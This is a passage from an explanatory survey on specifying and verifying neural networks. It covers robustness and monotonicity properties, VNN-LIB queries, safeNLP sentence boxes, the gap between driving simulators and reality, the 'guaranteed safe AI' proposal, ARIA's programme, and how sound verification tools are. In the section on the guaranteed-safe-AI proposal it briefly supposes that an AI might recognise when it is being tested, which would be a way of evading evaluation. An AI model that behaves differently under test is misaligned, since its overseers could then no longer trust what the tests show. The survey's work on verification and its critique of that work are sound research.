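Which side is right depends on why the engineers chose a network. Some networks replace a slow or bulky calculation whose results engineers already know how to check. The ACAS Xu networks replace a large table of advice, and other networks in the verification competition predict settings for a power grid or the position of a record in a database. Engineers can write down most of what these networks should do. The critics' argument is much stronger for images and language, where the right answer depends on what people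 see or mean.

### What engineers have managed to specify

The most common requirement is local robustness. For a network f and a given input x̂, Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

for all x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The formula requires that a small change to the input change the output only slightly. This matters because cameras are noisy and attackers exist. The formula also works for any image network without a definition of a pedestrian. But a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it. Verification queries therefore usually require the correct label too, which a person has to supply for each photograph. The proof then covers only the labelled photographs and their near-copies.

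Robustness can also be a misleading stand-in for correctness. Kaulen trained two CIFAR-10 networks of different widths, and the one with the higher certified accuracy made more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Engineers also cannot require robustness everywhere, because any network that gives more than one answer must have boundaries where its answer changes. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a version of the requirement that exempts inputs near these boundaries, where the network is unsure.

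Monotonicity requires the output to move in the right direction when an input changes. For example, databases use neural networks to estimate how many records a search will return, and the estimate shouldn't fall when the search is widened. A network can obey this rule and still give estimates that are a thousand times too high. The Collins Aerospace benchmark on component life tests a local form of the rule, with shifts of 5% to 20% from particular sensor readings.

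Physical limits come closer to what users need. In the power-grid benchmark, the power entering each node must match the power leaving it, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits, all within a tolerance. A plan that meets these conditions would pass even if it were wasteful. The benchmark's developers also adjusted the tolerance based on whether a simple attack could easily exceed it, so a proof doesn't necessarily show that a real grid could withstand the violations the tolerance allows.

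Closed-loop requirements describe the behaviour of the whole machine, such as the gap the cruise controller must keep or the stability of a drone, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target and falls along every path towards it. These requirements are the closest to the real aim, but they depend on a model of the machine. In the competition's stability benchmark, that model is itself a small neural network trained to imitate a drone.

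Some requirements are easy to write but hard to agree on. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe two kinds of fairness. Group fairness requires a model to give each outcome to the same share of every protected group, while individual fairness requires it to treat similar people similarly. The two can conflict, and although a solver can check either one, people must decide which to require. Dolcetti and colleagues think that even identifying the properties worth checking is harder for models that generate text or pictures.

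### The language of the queries

Even a clear requirement has to be written in a format that solvers accept. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, a file lists bounds on the network's input numbers and conditions on its outputs, and the solver looks for values that meet all of them. The file describes a failure, so the engineer has to reverse the requirement by hand. To prove that an output never exceeds 2.5, the engineer asks for an output above 2.5 and hopes that the solver finds none. The files are also long, which makes mistakes hard to spot. Cordeiro and colleagues' one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image.

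A requirement written in VNN-LIB 1.0 could refer to only one run of one network. Monotonicity compares two runs, so developers had to merge two copies of the network into one larger file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file isn't the one that will run in the product, and that solvers can't reuse results from one copy for the other. The language also had no sines or cosines, so the developers of the power-grid benchmark built the calculation of each violation into the network itself.

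Version 2.0 lets engineers declare several networks, or several runs of the same one. They can also refer to values inside a network and state which type of number it uses. One keyword marks two networks as having the same structure but different weights, which helps engineers compare a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues also define exactly what each query means, and checked the definitions with a proof assistant. The new version still has no sine or cosine functions.

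Suppose a braking network f receives the distance d to an obstacle and the car's speed v, and outputs a braking force. The engineer wants a closer obstacle never to lead to weaker braking at the same speed:

for all d, d′ and v in the permitted ranges: if d′ ≤ d, then f(d′, v) ≥ f(d, v).

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the engineer declares the network twice and marks the second declaration as equal to the first. The first run has inputs d and v and output b, and the second has inputs d′ and v′ and output b′. The query then asks for values with

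d′ ≤ d, v′ = v and b′ < b.

One requirement that can be written down is that braking must not decrease as the distance shrinks. If the network outputs 60% braking at 30 metres but only 50% at 29, those two runs are a counterexample. This property is useful because nobody has to specify the correct braking force, but that also means a network that never brakes satisfies it.

Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification. The tools could read most of these specifications, and used the old version when a specification contained something they could not parse.

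With higher-level languages, such as those in Vehicle and CAISAR, an engineer writes the requirement once, in a compact form, and a program produces the low-level queries. Someone still has to define how real things are represented as numbers, and this can introduce what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. For example, if a yes-or-no setting is encoded as 0 or 1, solvers usually check the whole range in between because that takes less computation than treating the two values as separate cases. They may then report a failure at 0.4, which doesn't correspond to any setting.

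### Sentences as boxes

The embedding gap is much wider for language. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) introduced the safeNLP benchmark, which is a good test of whether researchers can specify meaning. Clearly, a chatbot should admit that it is a machine whenever a user asks, however they phrase the question, and it should recognise requests for medical advice.

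Nobody can list every phrasing of a question, so the researchers took known questions and generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new wording. They encoded the sentences as points in a 30-dimensional space and drew the smallest box around each question and its variants. The specification is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in each box. *ANTONIO* (2023) describes the software that generates the variants, encodes the sentences and draws the boxes.

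For this to capture the real requirement, the boxes would have to contain all the sentences with the intended meaning, and only those. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tried to measure both. For the first, they generated 144,500 altered versions of questions such as "Are you a robot?" and counted how many fell inside a box. They also had ERAN, an incomplete verifier, try to prove the classifier's answer for each box:

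| Shape of the boxes | Boxes proved | Altered questions inside a box |
|---|---|---|
| Very small cube around each question (0.005 in each direction) | 88.7% | 2.0% |
| Larger cube around each question (0.05) | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Box around each question and six variants with changed words | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| One box around nearly all the questions | 0.0% | 50.9% |

The small cubes have a high proof rate but contain almost no new sentences. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The boxes around variants are a better compromise. When the researchers trained the classifier on these boxes and switched to Marabou, a complete verifier, the share proved rose from 1.8% to 45.1%. The 47.7% is probably too high, though, because many of the test sentences came from the same kinds of word change as the variants that defined the boxes. It also counts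 sentences in boxes without a proof.

In a later experiment, the researchers added chatbot rephrasings and counted only the boxes with a proof. For their best classifier, Marabou proved 73.5% of the medical boxes, which contained 70.6% of the variants. For the robot questions, the figures were 21.9% and 21.7%. These percentages are so close that the researchers may have tested the boxes on the same variants they used to build them. Each box contains the variants used to build it, so the two percentages would then be nearly equal automatically. The number of test variants also equals the number they had generated before drawing the boxes. This experiment may therefore show very little about new phrasings.

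To check whether the boxes contain only sentences with the right meaning, Casadio and colleagues tested variants of sentences with other meanings. Of 40,270 variants of sentences that are not about being a robot, 101 fell inside a proved box, including "You a chump". These 101 variants were in only 3 of the 3,400 boxes. None of the 12,709 variants of non-medical sentences fell inside a medical box.

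These error rates are low, but the test can't detect a rephrasing that changed the meaning of the original question, because such a sentence is inside the box by construction. For example, the chatbot turned a question about whether the user was talking to a human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Two people checked 50 of its rephrasings of sentences in the robot data set. One judged that 20% no longer belonged in the same category, and the other 24%, although they often disagreed about which ones. A similarity filter later removed a third of the chatbot's rephrasings of robot questions, but its scores were much more favorable than the human ratings.

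The boxes are better at excluding unwanted sentences than at including real questions, but for this chatbot, including real questions matters more. The proof doesn't cover a real question that falls outside every box. An unwanted sentence in a box does little harm, because at worst the chatbot says it is a machine when nobody asked.

### Specifying the whole system

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by writing requirements for the system instead of the network. NASA's FRET helps with this step. An engineer writes a sentence in restricted English, such as "When pedestrian_alert, the brake_controller shall within 0.3 seconds satisfy full_braking", and FRET translates it into temporal logic. Roughly, the result is

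always (if the alert comes on, then full braking begins within 0.3 seconds).

The fixed sentence structure makes the engineer think about the timing, which "brake promptly" leaves open. A monitor or model checker can then use the formula. But FRET treats "pedestrian_alert" as a signal that is either on or off. Restricted English doesn't solve the original problem of whether the alert comes on for every real pedestrian.

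A requirement for the whole car, such as never touching a pedestrian, can leave out the alert. Agogino notes that engineers can define such requirements even when the perception component is complex. This one depends on positions instead of pixels, and a simulator sets the pedestrian's position. Engineers can therefore check the requirement in simulation, together with one about completing the route, without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

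A proof still needs a description of the images the camera might produce. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition, so most specifications cover only small regions around the training examples. The error limits that Păsăreanu and colleagues derive avoid this problem, but someone has to measure whether the network meets them on real roads.

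System-level requirements seem better for perception, because they state what people need and work with simulation and monitoring as well as proof. Requirements for a single network are most useful when its inputs and outputs are physical quantities, as in the power grid and braking examples.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The strongest evidence for partial requirements would be that networks with more proved properties fail less often in use. Researchers could test this by putting two pedestrian detectors in similar cars, where both have the same ordinary accuracy but only one has proofs of robustness. If the one with proofs fails half as often, about a hundred failures in total over equal distances would usually be enough to show the difference. The detectors need equal accuracy because otherwise better training data might explain the result. Simulation would give an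 answer sooner, though only for the conditions the simulator can reproduce.

Engineers could test the critics' claim with less effort by using incident records. They could take a hundred failures of learned components and check whether each violated a requirement that someone could have written beforehand. To avoid hindsight, one team should write the requirements before seeing the failures, and another should match the failures to them. If most failures violated a written requirement, partial specifications would be much more useful than the critics think. Proofs about small pixel changes would have prevented few of the failures if most were ordinary misreadings of unusual scenes.

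The test for safeNLP is even simpler. Researchers could collect questions from real users, have people mark the ones that ask whether the chatbot is a machine, and count how many of those fall inside a proved box.

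## Does the analysed model match the deployed system?

Even when the requirement is clear, a tool can only check it against a model. People in the field agree that these models are imperfect, but disagree about whether engineers can measure the errors well enough to know what a result means for a real car. Supporters of proof and simulation generally think they can, at least for machines with well-understood physics. Critics reply that many accidents involve poor visibility or unpredictable people, and that nobody can put a limit on a model's errors in those conditions.

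### From the simulator to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this question directly. They built a digital copy of a test track in California, including the bumps in the road, and simulated a car that ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian at all times, and 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs broke this rule.

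The researchers then chose seven of the simulated cases and repeated them on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with similar cases that failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, like all similar cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and one of them ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs based on safe simulations, 14 (93.3%) stayed safe. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. But the percentages are rough. Even if the eight runs based on simulated failures were independent, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25%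 to 90%, and those runs repeated only two cases.

The one unexpected failure is more worrying, because the large margin in simulation did not hold on the track. In simulation, the car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres of the dummy.

Part of this difference arose because the track equipment required a person to start the dummy by hand. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope poorly. The simulated and real paths differed by roughly a metre on average over a whole run. Their largest differences were between 5 and 11, on a scale where one metre or one second counts as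 1.

A safety guarantee depends on the largest difference between the simulated and real distances to the pedestrian. If engineers could show that this difference never exceeds 1 metre, any simulated run in which the car stayed more than 3.5 metres away would also be safe on the track. If the difference could reach 5 metres, the simulated car would have to stay more than 7.5 metres away, which it did in none of the seven cases. Fremont and colleagues accept that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

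### Simulators that learn from real images

The 2020 simulator generated images much as a video game does. Newer simulators learn to generate scenes from recordings of real drives, and *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists products of this kind from NVIDIA, Applied Intuition and Waabi. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of soft coloured blobs to photographs of a place and can then show it from new positions. It compares one driving system in reality, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with these learned images. The system consistently failed to complete the scenario in the ordinary simulator, but with the learned images it completed every run, on a path closer to the one it took in reality.

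These results are preliminary, but they show that a simulator can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. Engineers who relied on the ordinary simulator would have tried to fix failures caused by its unrealistic images. Falsification tools could make this problem worse because they search for low scores and will also find those caused by rendering errors.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which part of a simulation causes the trouble. They ran hundreds of tests with a small model car indoors, using two driving systems and four set-ups:

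- Everything was simulated.
- The real car moved around the room, but the driving system received simulated images.
- The real car moved around the room and used its real camera, with virtual obstacles inserted into the pictures.
- Everything was real.

The second set-up corrects errors in the car's movement, and the third also corrects most errors in the images. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that errors in the images changed the car's behaviour more than errors in its movement did. Only the set-up with inserted obstacles reproduced the failures of the real system. This is a promising compromise, because hitting a virtual pedestrian injures nobody. But the tests used a model car on an indoor track, so they reveal little about how tyres behave on a wet road, where errors in movement may matter more.

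*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to engineers at several companies, whether a simulator is realistic enough depends on what it is used to test. A simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing the neural network that processes its camera images. The engineers also warned that the network itself can change, because developers have to convert and shrink it to run on the car's computer.

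### Right on average, wrong about the failures

Suppose glare affects 1% of scenes, and a pedestrian detector fails in half of those and no others. A simulator that draws the glare too faintly to cause any failures would still correctly predict whether the detector works in 99.5% of scenes, but it would miss every failure. Because failures are rare, a comparison across all scenes mostly measures how well the simulator reproduces easy ones.

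*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving network, trained only on real images, on real views and on synthetic versions of them. The score for the network's driving plans barely changed, from 62.3 on the real views to 61.0 on the synthetic ones. The network also maps the road, pavements and vehicles around it, and the accuracy of that map fell from 46.0 to 37.6, where 100 would be a perfect match. The planning score alone would have hidden this problem. The paper concludes that the synthetic images are good enough for evaluating plans. That seems fair for comparing planners, but using the same images to estimate how often the network overlooks a vehicle would be risky.

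Even matching outputs may not be enough to show that a simulation test is reliable. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering network that gives the same angle for a real image and its synthetic copy, but relies on the lane markings in one and on an odd patch of sky in the other. In simulation, the network then gets the right angle for the wrong reason, and might get the next scene wrong.

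To detect this, they search for a small change to each image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The places that have to change show which parts of the image the output depends on, and the researchers compare these parts between the real and synthetic images. Across ten image generators and three perception systems, neither realistic appearance nor matching outputs reliably predicted whether a system used the same parts of both images. In a separate check, the researchers planted a known difference of this kind, which their method found and a comparison of outputs missed. The evidence comes from one pair of matched data sets and doesn't show that these differences lead to crashes. The method for finding the important parts is also approximate. Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a simulator only because its images look realistic.

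### Who decides how often it rains?

Even a perfect simulator can give the wrong failure rate if engineers misjudge how often each condition occurs. Suppose a car fails in 10% of encounters in heavy rain at dusk. That condition adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate if engineers give it 1% of the weight, and 0.5 points if they give it 5%. Running more simulations would make either estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the fivefold difference between them.

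Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure probability as a sum over all inputs x:

failure probability = Σ (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × Op(x),

where Op(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. Engineers call Op the operational profile. The network determines the first factor, but the second depends on where, when and how people use the car. The same network therefore has a different failure rate in Norway and in Spain.

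The 2% failure rate in the simulated right turn also depends on when the pedestrian is assumed to start walking. Fremont and colleagues let the pedestrian start between 7 and 15 seconds after the car, with every moment equally likely. If they had extended the range to 23 seconds and found no failures in the added part, the rate would have been 1% for the same car. This dependence was harmless because they used the simulations only to choose track tests, but it would matter in a safety claim. The lower bound that ScenicProver calculated for its emergency brake similarly depends on its mix of weather and traffic.

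The system itself can also change the mix. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles driven before that change would then be weaker evidence of safety after it.

Engineers can easily fix part of this problem by publishing the failure rate for each condition separately, so that anyone can apply their own weights. They can also update the weights from recorded drives, and Bensalem and colleagues recommend estimating reliability from such data. Neither step helps with a condition missing from the list, although a run-time monitor may detect unfamiliar inputs.

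### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of analysis from cars and aircraft to the most powerful AI systems. They propose a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a system that might recognise a test or face determined attackers.

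The proposal depends mostly on the world model, and it ranks possible world models by how much safety they would provide. Trained black-box simulators, which would include the generators that stand in for cameras, are near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be valid simplifications of physical laws rank higher still.

People are too complicated to predict accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. This avoids having to guess, but it can force the system to be very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian 2 metres from the lane might run into it at 3 metres per second. The car would have 0.67 seconds to stop, so with the brakes from the earlier examples, it could go no faster than about 6 km/h. To allow a useful speed, engineers would have to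 assume that people don't suddenly run out, and then the guarantee would not cover those who do.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By the figures he cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk on Mars missions.

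His objection is strongest for biology. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of a real one to start from. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise calls the biology "wildly past the state of the art", though he supports using AI to write verified software.

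Dickson adds that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. A buyer would need to inspect the physical machine for hidden changes and manufacturing defects.

### How good are the replies?

One reply is that Dickson attacks a more ambitious goal than necessary. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who supports the proposal, says that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to prove things about existing ones. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attack by AI. For example, engineers might prove, without modelling the human body, that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That seems achievable, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

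Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life. Another commenter answers that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws. They use measurements and approximations that suit one purpose, such as calculating friction, and add a safety margin for whatever the approximations leave out. The commenter's account better describes how engineers model a car's brakes. A guarantee is still possible, but it depends on the measurements as well as the mathematics.

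Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three answers:

1. The world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. An AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
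3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The first answer is correct, but it requires a very low error probability. At ten steps a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. With an error probability of one in a million per step, the guarantee for that hour is only 96.5%. To reach 99.9%, the probability would have to be about one in 36 million. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that would take about 108 million steps without an error, or 3,000 hours of driving. A fleet of cars could record that much in days. But 99.9% allows one failure per thousand hours, which is poor for a car. Someone would also have to define what counts as an error in the model.

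The second answer is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own predictions may also be in a form that no human can check. The third answer is true, but methods still differ in how much they rely on models. For example, a track test uses real tyres on a real road, so it doesn't depend on a model of tyre grip.

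Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson would find the proposal much more reasonable if its supporters promised only rough estimates of failure rates. The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give accepts a bound on the probability of failure, and in some cases an estimate of such a bound. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4%. Nobody proved that the later bridges would stand, but the models were good enough to save lives. If a guarantee can be this kind of bound or estimate, the proposal seems realistic for power grids and industrial machines. Dickson's objection still seems right for a chatbot that must never mislead anyone, because the world model would have to include the people who read its answers.

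### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in critical uses.

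ARIA has since changed the plan a great deal. In November 2025, it stopped the strand that would have trained specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. Ammann's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moves the £18 million for that strand to software tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs. Ammann also writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", one of the original goals, has become less likely.

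The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is giving £22 million to eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, but existing projects in that area, including one that models medicine supply chains, will finish. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

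ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change, and doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. But the change moves the work to where Dickson's objection is weakest, because a program's code is already a precise description of what the program does. The work also has a good precedent in an American military programme, cited by Ammann, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable but wouldn't show whether anyone can model a busy street. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices later, and plans tools that check whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model.

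### Measuring the model's errors in public

Developers of simulators could help settle the disagreement by publishing error bounds. For each type of scenario, they would compare simulated runs with real ones not used to build the simulator, and report the largest differences as well as the average. If the distance to the pedestrian differed by less than 1 metre in all of 300 independent comparisons, engineers could be 95% confident that larger differences occur in fewer than 1% of such runs. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues, 300 track runs would take eight people about 12 half-days, plus setup time. That is practical for one right turn but not for thousands of scenarios, so most comparisons would have to use recordings from ordinary driving.

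Carmakers could also publish predictions before a new version goes on the road and then compare them with fleet data. Suppose a simulator predicts 20 emergency stops in the next 100,000 kilometres of rain. If it is right, the real number should usually be between about 12 and 29, so 40 would be strong evidence that the simulator or its assumed mix of conditions is wrong. Crashes are too rare for such a quick check. Emergency stops and near misses are more common, but a simulator might predict those well and still be wrong about crashes.

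A simpler check is whether the simulator ranks several driving systems in the same order as real-world tests do. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls a change in the order a "performance flip" and recommends it as a measure of the gap between simulation and reality. A simulator that gets the order right could help a carmaker choose between two versions of a driving system, even if the failure rates it predicts are wrong.

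The same kind of evidence would test the case for guaranteed safe AI. A team could publish a world model and a failure bound for a physical system, such as part of a power grid, and outsiders could compare them with several years of operation. Dickson's claim that such guarantees are out of reach would look much weaker if nearly everything that happened was within the range the model allowed, but he would have been right if serious failures kept coming from events the model had ruled out.

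## Can the tools' verdicts be trusted?

Even with a clear requirement and an accurate model, the verifier can be wrong, because its code may have bugs even if the method it implements is sound. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verification tools run to more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable.

Engineers can check a reported violation more easily than a reported proof. When a verifier reports a violation, it supplies a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. Most tools supply only the verdict when they report a proof, even though a false proof is the more dangerous mistake.

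### Rounded numbers and converted networks

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact answer doesn't fit. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different processors may add them in a different order. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines.

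Rounding can also make the verifier's own bounds slightly too tight. A tool can prevent this by always rounding its bounds outwards, though this makes it slower and less precise. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, but not on a GPU. Even a verifier that calculated exactly would prove something about an ideal network, while the car runs the rounded one. The difference is usually tiny, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that attackers can exploit bugs and numerical imprecision in solvers.

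A larger difference can arise when developers convert and shrink a network for the car's computer. In the small network from the section on solvers, the output y never exceeds 2. If the conversion changes the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.004, the largest output becomes 2.008. The proof that y never exceeds 2 would no longer apply, but a proven limit of 2.5 would still hold. Engineers can therefore leave a margin, as long as they know how far the two networks' outputs can differ. They can also run the verifier on the converted network, if the verifier supports that network's arithmetic.

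### When is a counterexample valid?

The rounding problem arose in the 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the specification on the machine that produced them but not on the machine that checked them. They published two sets of results, one with strict checking and one that also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth.

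Under strict checking, SobolBox had 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, NeuralSAT had 5 and CORA had 2. SobolBox's total is unsurprising because it samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

The small tolerance changed how many proofs the tools got credit for:

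| Tool | Proofs credited, strict checking | Proofs credited, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 |

Presumably the tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these overruled other tools' proofs. The proofs may still have been right, because relaxing a constraint can change the true answer. In the small network, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and y never exceeds 2. If the checker also accepts inputs up to 1.000001, then x₁ = 1.000001 and x₂ = 0 give y = 2.000002, which violates the property. So one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

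For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input, using fixed software versions and an ordinary processor. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any proof of the same property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against a tool that reported a proof.

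In the small network, a tool could return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample to "y never exceeds 2". The output is exactly 2, which is within 0.0001 of a violation, so this tool and one that proved the property would both get full points. This scoring is fair for a competition because rounding errors don't decide who wins. An engineer still has to decide which answer to act on, and should probably treat a property with so little margin as unproved. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases could come out differently on another system, because the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic.

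These are the penalties in the 2026 regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Correct answers | Where most penalties arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | Logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | Distorted handwritten digits (7) |
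| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | Logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had no penalties. Tools are penalized for false proofs, but also for invalid or missing counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. That would explain most of Agate's penalties, since it got 661 of them on the sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 662 real violations.

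### Planting counterexamples

The number of penalties can also be too low, because the organisers normally recognise a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. They can therefore miss errors on the hardest queries. On the image generators in 2026, SobolBox was credited with nine proofs, although no other tool was credited with more than eight.

In 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every property in the vision transformer benchmark, but its results later turned out to be unsound, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). ACT's perfect score in 2026 may come from a better method, but given this history, it would be unwise to rely on that score without further evidence.

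One remedy is to use queries whose answers are known in advance. The logic puzzle benchmark does this by turning 100 puzzles, half of them solvable, into small networks. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right.

SoundnessBench tests false proofs more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on random data and planted counterexamples in them:

1. They chose 20 inputs for each network and drew a region around each. In half of the regions they picked a random point near the edge to be the counterexample.
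2. They trained the network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin, and to resist attacks everywhere else.
3. They attacked each region with far more effort than a verifier normally spends, and discarded every planted counterexample that an attack found.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for any region containing one is wrong. Each network also has 10 ordinary regions, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

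According to the published percentages, α,β-CROWN gave 10 false proofs when it split ReLUs into cases and 7 when it split the input region. NeuralSAT gave 10 and 4, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, including 19 on vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, though neither could handle the transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Some image networks contain average pooling layers, which slide a small window across the image and replace the values inside it with their average. Both tools calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated every window as moving by its own width. When a window moved by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it worked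 with an outside optimisation program, but haven't confirmed the cause.

Running several verifiers is a weaker safeguard when they share a library. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, so counting their agreement on a pooling network as two results would have meant counting the same library's result twice. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT would probably be stronger evidence, since their main methods differ.

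The 2026 competition used a new version of SoundnessBench with two networks. This is the benchmark of 60 queries on which SuperSimple found no counterexamples:

| Tool | Correct proofs | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

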